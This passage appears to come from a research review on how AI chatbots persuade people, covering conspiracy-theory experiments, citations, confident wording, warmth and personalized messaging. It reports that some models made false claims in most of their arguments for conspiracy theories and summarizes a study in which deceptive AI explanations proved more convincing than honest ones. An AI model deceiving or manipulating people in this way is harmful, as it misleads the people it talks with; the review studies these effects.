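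The table gives the average change in belief in those three experiments. It leaves out GPT-5.2, which mostly declined to argue for the theories.

| Model | Rise when arguing for the theory (points) | Fall when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
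| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

Truth had no consistent advantage. For both versions of GPT-4o, the difference between arguing for the theories and arguing against them was small enough to be chance. Claude changed people's beliefs more when it argued for the theories, and Gemini when it argued against them. Inventing more evidence didn't obviously help, either. Of the three newer models, Claude made the smallest share of false claims and raised belief the most, while Gemini made the largest share and raised it the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the figures fit the British finding that falsehood isn't what makes AI persuasive. The newer models also wrote two to three times as many words per conversation as GPT-4o, which may be one reason they changed people's beliefs more.

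The experiments had no control group, so these figures are changes from before to after the conversation, not persuasive effects in the sense used so far. Costello and colleagues left out a control group because earlier studies had found almost no change in people who chatted with an AI about something else. Because participants were randomly assigned, the total difference between the two groups is still reliable (25.7 points for GPT-4o without safeguards), but how much of it came from each direction is uncertain. If belief would have fallen by two points anyway, the real effects would be 15.6 points for the theory and 10.1 against it. A small advantage for either side could therefore be an artefact.

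The chatbot produced large changes in belief more often when it argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Part of the difference may be because the average participant started at 55, which left more room to fall than to rise. But people rated the chatbot's arguments for the theory as stronger than its arguments against it (4.1 compared with 3.8 out of 5) and as containing more information that was new to them (6.2 compared with 5.1 out of 10). That may be because they had chosen theories they half believed, so a chatbot that argued against one was telling them they were wrong.

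### What people would post

Truth had its clearest advantage in what people said they would share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to publish it. Five language models then scored which side each post took.

After hearing the case against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.2 points. Hearing the case for the theory raised the share who would publish a supporting post by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, both on the edge of statistical significance, and Gemini produced no clear change. In conversations where the chatbot argued its assigned side, arguing against a theory changed posting about three times as much as arguing for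 it.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about sharing claims that might be false, because posting something false can damage their reputation. The gap in posting supports this, since it was just as large among people whose private belief hadn't moved in the direction the chatbot was pushing. But the caution may have little to do with recognizing truth. People know that conspiracy theories are disreputable, and nearly all the theories in the study were false, so the study can't show whether people would be equally careful with a false claim that sounds respectable. The posts were also hypothetical, because getting people to publish real ones would have been unethical.

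### Misleading people with true claims

Most of what GPT-4o said in favor of the conspiracy theories was accurate. Its claims for the theories averaged 65 out of 100 for accuracy without safeguards and 67.5 with them, while its claims against them averaged 77 and 87. Costello and colleagues found that in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, nearly as much as in all conversations.

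The researchers didn't assign accuracy at random, which weakens this comparison. Some theories have more true facts that seem to support them, and people who pick those theories may be easier to persuade. Still, the effect was almost as large in the conversations with the fewest false claims, so false claims seem unlikely to account for most of it.

Costello and colleagues describe this as a gap between local truth (whether each claim is accurate) and global truth (whether the overall conclusion is accurate). The British accuracy scores measure only local truth, so a conversation in which every claim was true would score perfectly even if the chatbot had left out all the evidence against its conclusion.

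### Citations that don't support the claim

A named source is the most familiar form of apparent evidence, and researchers can easily make one worthless without changing the text around it. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans answers that Google's AI had written to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Some people saw the answers alone. Others saw them with references, and the researchers randomly varied whether those links were valid, or broken or invented.

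References made people trust the answers more and feel more willing to share them, and invalid references had as much effect as valid ones. The increase was statistically significant for the questions on inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs replaced by AI, but not for the other six, on gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines and climate change. People may already have firmer opinions on some of those six subjects, which would reduce the effect of a reference.

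Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that people trusted a chatbot's answers less when the citations were random than when they were relevant, but still more than when there were none. The 303 participants asked whatever they liked, and each answer came with no citations, one or five. The random citations were taken from a previous participant's unrelated question. Five citations did not increase trust more than one. People hovered over a citation to see where it led in fewer than 10% of the answers that had any, and those who did rated the answers lower. They may have lost trust because of what they saw, or checked because they were already doubtful.

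*Search Arena* (2025) reports a similar pattern in users' choices between two AI answers. Citations that supported the claim and irrelevant citations were almost equally associated with an answer being chosen (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). This correlation may not be causal, since answers with many citations may be better in other ways.

Experts seem harder to impress with citations. On a similar platform for scientific questions, *SciArena* (2025) reports that users clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 of that platform's comparisons, judged by 102 researchers. When the length and content of the answers were held constant, an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. In a smaller set of comparisons, judges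 also penalized answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists. These judges knew the subject, had access to the sources and were there to evaluate the answers, unlike most people talking to a chatbot. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people often ignored links, although those who did check sources became better at judging when to rely on the AI.

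These citation studies measured whether people trusted or preferred an answer, not whether they changed their opinion on an issue. So they show that a worthless source can make a claim more credible, but not how much of a chatbot's persuasive effect depends on that added credibility.

### Reasons or the look of reasons

The hopeful interpretation of these findings is that people respond to reasons, and facts persuade them because facts are relevant to the question. True conclusions usually have more and better evidence behind them, so people should come to accept them in the long run. The worry is that people respond to anything that looks like a reason, so a persuader can make any conclusion attractive by surrounding it with figures and sources.

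The finding that false claims persuade as well as true ones fits both interpretations, though it may seem to favor the worried one. A false passenger forecast will still persuade someone who reasons well if they have no way of knowing it is false. To separate the two interpretations, an experiment has to vary something a listener can judge from the conversation itself, such as whether a claim would support the conclusion if it were true.

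*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) came close to doing this with GPT-3, a much older model. The 1,192 participants rated whether headlines or trivia statements were true, saw an AI's verdict with or without an explanation, and could then change their answer. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than either deceptive verdicts alone or honest explanations did. But they were less credible when the reason didn't support the verdict, for example if the AI had said that a report of a bus strike must be true because the city has a lot of buses. So people noticed irrelevant reasons at least some of the time, even though they failed to notice false ones.

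The British study hints at something similar. Under the norms instruction, models made extra claims about what other people believe, but these didn't make them more persuasive. The citation experiments point the other way, since a random link still raised trust. But readers can see an irrelevant argument on the screen, while finding out that a link is irrelevant takes an extra step, which people rarely took.

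The best explanation seems to be that people judge whether a claim would matter if it were true, and take its truth mostly on trust. This trust can be reasonable. In the British study, someone who assumed that four in five of a chatbot's claims were accurate would have been about right, on average. The same assumption would have been badly wrong with Gemini arguing for a conspiracy theory, when almost nine in ten of its claims were false. People could not have reliably told the two cases apart from the conversation alone.

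The true side can still have an advantage if the persuader has to argue accurately. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its case for conspiracy theories became much less persuasive, while its case against them was about as persuasive as before.

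## Confident tone, warmth and fluent style

A chatbot can present the same facts about a tram line clearly or confusingly, confidently or cautiously, and in a friendly or businesslike tone. If these differences in style explained much of AI's persuasive effect, some of the effect attributed to the number of claims would be due to their wording.

Fluency is how easy a text is to follow. Warmth is friendliness toward the reader, shown for example through greetings, praise or emojis. Expressed certainty depends partly on individual words, which researchers can count. Hedges such as "maybe" and "probably" lower it, and intensifiers raise it. Intensifiers include boosters, which express a high degree ("deeply"), and maximizers, which express the highest degree ("completely", "totally"). Whole phrases can also raise or lower expressed certainty. The experiment in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*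 (2025) compares AI answers that use words like "Undoubtedly" with answers that use phrases like "It is not clear".

A confident tone, warmth and fluent style don't have to occur together. For example, a letter from the tax office can sound certain but be cold and hard to read.

### Two routes to persuasion

The best-known theory of when style matters is the Elaboration Likelihood Model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. It describes two routes to persuasion. People take the central route when they weigh the reasons in a message, which is more likely when the issue matters to them and they have the time and knowledge to think about it. They take the peripheral route when they go by surface cues, such as whether the speaker sounds expert or likeable. The model predicts that the central route produces lasting change and the peripheral route temporary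 change, according to the summary in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026).

If chatbots persuade mainly through the central route, tone should matter little, and weak arguments should fail however confident they sound. If chatbots persuade mainly through the peripheral route, confident or friendly wording should help even weak arguments, especially with people who are distracted or don't care much about the topic.

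The same feature of a message can work through either route, so the routes are hard to tell apart by looking at the message. Clear writing, for example, can help people understand an argument or just make its author seem competent.

If AI's long, fast messages persuade by keeping people from thinking, their effect should fade faster than that of human persuaders. A follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues partly tests this. In September 2026, they contacted the participants in their comparison of AI and expert humans again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, so AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans 5%. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the humans' remaining effect was too small to measure well. Its 95% interval ran from −1.1 to 1.9 points, so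 they may have kept anything from none of their effect to about a quarter of it.

### Intensifiers in a paid quiz

The main evidence that confident wording helps AI persuade comes from Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They had 888 people take a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted about each question with either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions, chosen at random, and the wrong answer on the others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

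Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 67.5% of the time and the human's 59.9% of the time. Claude led by 3.5 percentage points when arguing for right answers and by 10.3 points when arguing for wrong ones.

To find out why, Liu and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the lead runs through a particular feature of the text:

*part of the lead* = *a* × *b*,

where *a* is how much more of the feature Claude's messages contained, and *b* is how much more often people complied for each extra unit of it. For maximizers, *a* was 0.15 and *b* was 10.4, which gives about 1.5 points. When the researchers analyzed five features together (length, emotional tone, hedges, boosters and maximizers), maximizers accounted for 1.4 points of a 7.9-point lead, or about 18%. Claude also used fewer hedges and fewer boosters than the humans, but neither predicted whether people complied.

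Maximizers were the only feature with a statistically significant share, but length had a larger estimated share, at 4.8 points (95% interval −1.4 to 10.9). Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans 14, so length may well have mattered more than confident wording, though the study couldn't measure length's contribution precisely.

The analysis was also exploratory, and the researchers didn't randomize anyone's wording. They counted words without regard to context, so the "completely" in "I'm not completely sure" would count as a maximizer. A follow-up with the model DeepSeek v3 is another reason for caution. DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude, but people followed it only slightly more often than they had followed the humans (62.6% compared with 59.3%), a difference that could be due to chance.

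### Why the expert study disagrees

Hackenburg and colleagues did not find the same pattern when they compared AI with expert humans. Adjusting for maximizers, boosters and hedges did not reduce the AI's advantage.

| | Liu and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's task | Choose between two answers | Rate support for a policy |
| Length of AI's text | 70 words per question | 294 words per message |
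| Length of humans' text | 14 words per question | 54 words per message (debaters) |
| AI's maximizers compared with humans' | More | Fewer |
| AI's boosters compared with humans' | Fewer | Fewer |
| AI's hedges compared with humans' | Fewer | Fewer |
| Did certainty explain AI's lead? | Partly, through maximizers | No |

The two results conflict less than they seem to. A feature can explain AI's lead only if AI uses it more than humans do (*a* is positive) and it persuades people (*b* is positive). In the expert study, AI used fewer maximizers than the humans did, so maximizers couldn't have produced its lead even if they did persuade people. The studies disagree about how AI writes, but not necessarily about how people respond to confident wording.

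AI's writing may differ between studies because of the models and their instructions. The expert study used newer models and instructed them to persuade with information, and a chatbot that cites many figures may use words like "absolutely" less often.

People may also have responded differently to confidence in the two tasks. Someone who is torn between two quiz answers and can't look anything up has little to judge except how sure the other side sounds. A 14-minute conversation with dozens of claims about a policy gives people much more to judge. The Elaboration Likelihood Model would predict this difference, since the quiz takers had a financial reason to think but often lacked the knowledge to do it well.

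Confidence can also backfire. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, cites research in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility once they turned out to be wrong. Something similar seems to have happened in the quiz. Claude's lead over the humans started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, and compliance with Claude fell clearly only on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. Overall compliance with Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5% after quiz takers had remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. There was no clear drop when the persuader was human.

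People may rarely hold a chatbot's errors against it when it argues about policy, because they have to notice the errors first. Participants in the expert study barely noticed which persuaders were making false claims.

### Experiments that vary expressed certainty

Researchers can avoid the problems of counting words by choosing the wording themselves. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this with 800 participants in *Critical or Compliant?*. Each person saw a picture and a short scenario, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. The researchers kept the content the same but randomly varied whether the wording was hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "without doubt"). They also planted errors in much of the reasoning.

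Confident wording lowered people's odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. It hardly changed their agreement with the verdict (a drop of 0.08 on a seven-point scale) or their trust in the system. The researchers didn't ask for people's opinions beforehand, but because assignment was random, any sizeable effect on moral judgments should have appeared as a difference in agreement between the two wordings. The result for errors is harder to interpret because the estimate combines cases where the reasoning was flawed with cases where it was sound. Confident wording may have made people worse at finding errors, or just less willing to report them.

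Studies of reliance, or following an AI's advice, find much larger effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an AI's answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people trusted it less, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers.

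A hedge carries information, and someone who can't check a medical answer is right to rely on it less when it includes a warning that it may be wrong. These results therefore don't show that certainty is a superficial trick. People also treat advice on a factual question differently from an argument about something they can judge for themselves. This may be why Park and colleagues found no effect on agreement, since their participants could look at the scene and form their own view.

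In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied persuasive language as a whole. They asked 320 people to predict people's incomes or students' grades with the help of an AI. Some saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw an explanation in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The explanations were similar in length and reading level. Seeing an explanation made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, but more persuasive language didn't clearly change how accurate their decisions were. The study measured reliance on the AI, not opinion change, and the AI wrote each version from scratch, so the content could have varied along with the style.

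### Warmth

Chatbots are often friendly by default. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) had three older models, including GPT-3.5, reply to posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Nearly all the replies expressed trust with phrases like the one in the title. Such expressions were among the least common features of the human comments that had changed a poster's mind. Those comments were more likely than other human comments to share knowledge or point out similarities. Crowdworkers thought the AI's reply was more likely to change the poster's view in 83% of comparisons, but they were guessing how someone else would react.

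Yazan and colleagues tested warmth more directly with 407 people in Britain and an AI assistant that argued against experts' advice on a fictional flood barrier. The warm version praised the question first ("Great question") and added emojis, but used the same counterarguments as the neutral one. The neutral assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts by 11.5 points on a 100-point scale, and the warm one lowered it by 4.0. After adjustment for differences between the groups, warmth reduced the effect by 7.7 points (95% interval 1.1 to 14.3).

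The finding doesn't apply to warmth in general. When the assistant also tied its explanations to the person's background, warmth made no clear difference. Averaged over both situations, warmth reduced the shift in confidence by 1.9 points, which could easily be chance. Even when warmth reduced the shift, it did not detectably change how many people rejected the budget experts had recommended.

The warm assistant may have done worse because its praise made people suspect that it was trying to win them over, or because its emojis looked unprofessional in a discussion of flood risk. Participants also rated the neutral versions above the midpoint for warmth, so the experiment compared a fairly friendly assistant with an effusive one.

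### Matching tone to personality

Each person may instead respond best to a tone like their own. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested this with 240 American investors, who ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a particular ranking, and ranked them again. For half of the investors, the AI matched its tone, punctuation, hedging and reply length to their scores on a personality test. A very extraverted person, for example, got exclamation marks and emojis.

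With a matched style, 53.3% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 40.8% without one. That difference was just statistically significant on its own (p = 0.044) but not after the researchers corrected for testing eight outcomes (p = 0.351). The matched style also did not bring people closer to the ranking the AI was arguing for, although tying the argument to their circumstances, which the study varied separately, did bring them closer.

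Participants barely noticed the style matching. They rated how well the AI's style fitted their own at 5.2 out of 7 with matching and 4.7 without. The study was therefore not a strong test of style matching, and it was also too small to detect a weak effect reliably. It still suggests that copying someone's manner is not an easy way to change their decisions.

### Isolating fluency

Fluency is the hardest of the three to assess, but AI's success does not seem to come from writing that is easier to read than humans'. In the quiz, Claude's messages were harder to read, with a standard formula putting them at an eighth-grade US reading level and the humans' between third and fourth grade. In the flood-barrier experiment, the neutral assistant persuaded people most although its answers were the hardest to read, and within each group, easier answers were not associated with larger changes in confidence.

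Neither study varied readability on its own. The formulas measure word and sentence length, so a well-organized argument with technical terms can score worse than a confused one written in short words. None of the studies described here varied fluency while keeping the content fixed, so they can't show how much of AI's persuasive effect comes from fluency.

An experiment on style could start with a fixed list of, say, 12 claims about a policy. A model would turn the list into eight messages, one for every combination of clear or clumsy, certain or hedged, and warm or neutral. The clumsy versions would have tangled sentences and a confusing order but the same claims, sources and length. Independent readers would list the claims in each message to check that they matched the original list. Participants would rate the policy before and after reading one message, and a control group would read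 about something else.

Certainty would be the hardest feature to separate from content, because "the line might carry 30,000 people" is a weaker claim than "the line will carry 30,000 people". The hedges could instead describe the speaker ("I'm not an expert, but"), though this also gives the reader information. To test the Elaboration Likelihood Model as well, the researchers could have half the participants read under time pressure, which should make style matter more and reasons less.

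Such an experiment would need many more people than the studies of warmth and style matching. The number required in each of two groups is roughly

*n* = 16 × (*SD* / *difference*)²,

for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference, where *SD* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's changes in opinion vary. In the flood-barrier experiment it was about 24 points. Detecting a 2-point effect of fluency would then take about 2,300 people with clear messages and as many with clumsy ones. The same 4,600 people could also test certainty and warmth, since each would read a message that varied all three. Adjusting for people's starting opinions would reduce the number somewhat, but a study with 240 or 400 participants would still miss most effects of that size.

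## Personalizing a message to a profile

A chatbot that knows something about its recipient can adjust its tone and also choose which facts to mention, which worries to answer and which values to appeal to. Most research on AI personalization concerns these choices of content. The results seem contradictory, with some studies reporting that personalized messages clearly work better than generic ones and others that they work no better. Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compared the personalized messages with, and from small samples.

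### What a profile can contain

Researchers have mainly tried personalizing messages with five kinds of information. The last column gives invented examples of how each might change an argument for a tram line.

| Kind of profile | What the model learns | How the argument might change |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Age, gender, education, religion, occupation, location | A retired person hears about step-free access |
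| Party and ideology | Party, position from left to right, interest in politics | A conservative hears about trade for local shops |
| Stated opinion and reasons | The person's rating of the proposal and their explanation | Someone who complained about building noise hears how long the work would last |
| Personality | Scores on traits such as extraversion | An extravert hears about evenings out in town |
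| Moral values | How much the person cares about fairness, loyalty and so on | Someone who values fairness hears about people who can't afford a car |

Personality here usually means the Big Five, a standard set of traits: openness to new experiences, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry). Researchers often describe moral values using five "moral foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

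The simplest way to give a model a person's profile is to write it into the prompt. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) gave GPT-4 a list of a person's attributes and asked for an argument that would persuade them without mentioning those attributes, so that readers wouldn't notice the tailoring. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) used shorter prompts, such as a request for an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". The alternative is to train a model on conversations paired with profiles, so that it can learn which arguments work on which people.

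In most of these experiments, participants had just provided the information in questionnaires. A campaign usually has to guess some of it from voter records or online behaviour, as Cambridge Analytica did. The experiments therefore often used better data than a campaign would have, at least for the traits they covered.

### Three methods in the British study

Hackenburg and colleagues tried both approaches in their British study, using three methods:

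1. **Profile in the prompt.** In the first experiment, they added some participants' starting ratings and written reasons to the model's instructions.
2. **Training on profiles.** In the second experiment, they trained models on successful conversations, about half of which came with a profile. Besides the rating and reasons, the profile gave the person's age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their opinion, and view of how important the issue was.
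3. **Personalized reward model.** In the second and third experiments, the reward model that picked the chatbot's replies had learned from a similar mix of conversations. In a random half of the new conversations, it could see the participant's profile.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the gain from personalization separately for each combination of experiment, type of model and training method, then averaged the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The average gain was 0.43 percentage points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and the gains were similar in size for all three methods. Because the interval excludes zero, personalization probably did help. But conversations without it already moved people by 8.5 points, so personalization made conversations only about 5% more persuasive. Even a gain of 0.64 points would be small compared with the study's average effect of about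 9.4 points.

The design may understate what personalization can do. The chatbot without a profile could still learn about people from what they typed, and someone who has just written out their reasons will probably repeat them in the conversation. The 0.43 points therefore measure only the value of having the information in advance. The training methods were also limited, because training models to imitate successful conversations barely made them more persuasive even without profiles, and a reward model can only choose among replies the chatbot wrote. The prompt method had neither problem, but its gain was also small.

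### One message from GPT-4

A profile should matter more when the model gets only one message and can't learn from replies. Hackenburg and Margetts tested this in 2023 with 8,587 Americans. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read a message of about 200 words on one of four issues. GPT-4 wrote each message for the reader's own profile, for a false profile, or for nobody in particular. The profiles used ten attributes, seven demographic and three political. The table gives the persuasive effects in percentage points.

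| Issue | Personalized | Generic | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On China and NATO, the personalized messages were significantly less persuasive than the generic ones. On renewable energy, neither kind of message persuaded people, possibly because nearly everyone already agreed. Averaged over the four issues, the generic messages were 1.4 points more persuasive than the personalized ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.226).

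Giving GPT-4 more information didn't clearly help either. Each extra attribute was associated with a gain of 0.13 points (p = 0.20), and no single attribute worked better than the others. People aged 46 or over responded more to the personalized messages than younger people did, but the researchers checked six characteristics, so that difference may be a coincidence.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best case for a policy may depend little on who is reading it. GPT-4 may have been wrong about what particular groups believe. Or it may have been right about the average member of a group but treated every member as average, which produces stereotyped messages. Newer models could do better if the second or third explanation is right, but not if the first is.

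This result is compatible with the British one. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference of very roughly −3.6 to 0.9 points, which includes the British study's gain of 0.43. The American experiment makes a large benefit from demographic tailoring by GPT-4 unlikely, but it couldn't have detected a small one.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found in two studies of controversial American issues that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. But the two studies may have been too small to detect an effect of tailoring. The much larger British study found that conversations beat static messages by about three points. If the two American studies missed an effect of that size, they could easily have missed a tailoring effect of less than one point.

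### Messages for the wrong personality

The studies most often cited in favour of personalization mainly compared matched messages with mismatched ones. Matz and colleagues ran seven of these studies, with 1,788 participants in total, using GPT-3 and an early version of ChatGPT. In the first two, people saw pairs of iPhone ads, such as one for extraverts and one for introverts, and marked on a scale which they found more effective. They also took a personality test. In the larger of the two, with 471 people, those who were one standard deviation more extraverted leaned 0.29 standard deviations further toward the ad for extraverts. Openness and conscientiousness had similar but smaller effects, and agreeableness had none. Telling people that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities didn't noticeably change the results.

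Other traits gave mixed results. Ads for climate action worked better when matched to people's moral values of loyalty, fairness or authority, but not care or purity. Matching messages about exercise to whether people focus on gaining good outcomes or avoiding bad ones had no clear effect.

The matching effect was also weaker when people were asked how much money they would spend. In a study of 320 people, each saw only one iPhone ad and one climate speech. They rated matched messages as more effective, but it wasn't clear that matching made them willing to pay more for the phone or donate more to the politician.

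These studies show that people differ in which messages they like, as personalization requires, but not that a matched message works better than a good generic one. An extravert may prefer an ad written for extraverts to one written for introverts, and still like a generic ad as much as the matched one.

Only the last study by Matz and colleagues made that comparison. They invited back 297 people who had taken the personality test months earlier and did the following for each person:

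1. They worked out how the person's openness, conscientiousness and extraversion ranked among all participants.
2. They picked the trait on which the person was furthest from average. Someone at the 40th percentile for openness, the 70th for extraversion and the 15th for conscientiousness counted as low in conscientiousness.
3. They asked ChatGPT for an ad for a weekend in Rome and an ad for Nike sneakers, both tailored to that one trait.
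4. They compared these ads with generic ones that ChatGPT had written from the same request without the tailoring.

Matz and colleagues present the result as further evidence that personalization works. The comparison is fair in that only the tailoring differed, but the researchers asked only for "a short ad", so the generic versions may not have been the most persuasive that ChatGPT could write. They used a single trait because, in their trials with fuller profiles, ChatGPT added an appeal for each trait instead of combining them into one argument. A long profile may therefore be of little use to a model that can't work out what the details mean together.

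In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) ran four studies of personalized political ads. They asked whether AI could act as a "manipulation machine" that, without human help, infers people's personalities from the text they read and exploits their individual weaknesses. They found that personalized ads were more persuasive than non-personalized ones.

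### Newer studies of ads and donations

*LLM-Generated Ads*, from December 2025, also tested matching ads to personality. In its first experiment, 400 people each rated one ad for a fictional phone. Either GPT-3.5 or a human had written the ad for people high in openness or high in neuroticism. GPT-3.5's openness ad got a liking score of 4.14 out of 5 from people high in openness and 3.71 from others. Stated interest in buying the phone showed a similar gap. Matching made no clear difference for the neuroticism ads, which the matched group rated slightly lower.

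There was no generic ad, and the comparison was between different people who had seen the same ad. People who like new experiences may be keener on new phones whatever the ad says. Similarly, in the study by Matz and colleagues, extraverts were willing to pay more for an iPhone regardless of which ad they had seen.

The second advertising experiment dropped personalization and used general techniques such as expert endorsement. In that experiment, 59.1% of 800 people preferred the AI's ad to the human's, whereas AI and human ads had been about equally popular in the first. But the second experiment also used much newer models and added AI-made images. Either change could explain the difference, so the results don't show that AI is better at generic persuasion than at personalization.

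In the two donation experiments by Caffier and colleagues, personalized appeals clearly beat generic ones only in the second. Mismatched appeals raised the least in both, although in the second they raised almost as much as generic ones.

Participants' ratings of the AI-written appeals make the benefit of personalization look even less certain. In the second experiment, they rated personalized appeals about as convincing as generic ones (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), and mismatched appeals, which were aimed at the wrong audience, as less convincing than either (4.55).

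The relative gain in donations in the second experiment was nearly a quarter, much more than the British study's 5%. But people saw all six appeals side by side, and money for one charity often came at the expense of another, so the result may be better evidence of which appeal wins a direct competition than of how much extra people would give. The percentages also combine AI-written and human-written appeals, and the researchers found no clear difference in how much personalization helped each.

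### A debate with human opponents

The best-known result in favour of personalization compares AI with humans. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people debated an issue online with either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received demographic facts about the person they were debating. GPT-4 with those facts was more persuasive than humans about two-thirds of the time.

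Measuring what the personal data added requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The experiment included both versions but was small. Hölbling and colleagues list 300 participants for the comparison between humans and GPT-4 with personal data, and another 300 for the comparison without it. If GPT-4 clearly beats humans with the data but not without it, that still doesn't show that the data made the difference, because one result can be statistically significant and the other not, even when the real gap between them is tiny.

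### Why small studies disagree

The rule of thumb that gave the sample size for a test of fluency also shows how hard a small gain from personalization is to detect. Assume that people's opinions after the message have a standard deviation of 20 points. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points would then need

16 × 20² / 0.43² ≈ 35,000 people

in each group, or 70,000 altogether. If adjusting for starting opinions reduced the spread to 15 points, it would still need over 19,000 per group. The British study could measure so small a gain because it included more than 91,000 persuasive conversations.

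Turning the formula around gives the smallest gain that a study of a given size could reliably detect.

| People in each group | Smallest gain with an 80% chance of detection (points) |
|---|---|
| 150 | 6.5 |
| 300 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 5,000 | 1.1 |
| 35,000 | 0.43 |

Suppose the true gain is 0.43 points and many teams run the same experiment with 300 people in each group. Their estimates will typically be off by a point or two in either direction. About four in ten teams will find that personalization made the message slightly worse. Fewer than one in twenty will find a statistically significant gain, which would have to be at least 3.2 points, over seven times the true value. If journals are also more likely to publish significant results, readers will see a few large gains among many results with no significant gain, even though every team studied the same small effect.

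*Sensed but Not Told*, a recent experiment, tested an unusual kind of profile. In it, 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot about opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size and adapted its tone to them. Opinions shifted 0.57 points more in these conversations on a seven-point scale, or about 9.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale. This is about 20 times the British estimate, but it is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 18 points. The chatbot also had extra instructions in these conversations and asked fewer questions, so the measurements themselves may not have caused the extra shift.

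The formula applies to experiments in which each person sees one kind of message. When everyone sees several kinds, as in the donation study, researchers can compare each person's responses to the different kinds, so they need fewer people. Chance can't explain why matched ads beat mismatched ones in study after study. But this doesn't show that matched ads beat generic ones, since a mismatched message can do worse than a generic one.

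### Are demographics the wrong thing to match?

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who had both worked on the iPhone studies, replied to the GPT-4 experiment in a letter to the journal that published it. They argued that its result didn't show that AI personalization fails, because GPT-4 hadn't personalized the messages enough and had worked with "simple sociodemographics" instead of "rich psychological characteristics". Two 40-year-old teachers who vote for the same party may have very different personalities, so a message for one may not suit the other.

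In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the first point. Their participants had hardly noticed the tailoring. Readers of a personalized message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of a generic one to say it would appeal most to people somewhat like themselves. Hackenburg and Margetts also agreed that future experiments might find an advantage for personalization.

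They rejected the second point. Decades of research show that party, race, age and gender are closely related to political attitudes, and these are the facts that campaigns actually have. They added that their own study directly measured opinion change in a large randomized experiment, unlike several studies that Teeny and Matz cited, including the iPhone studies and the work by Simchon and colleagues.

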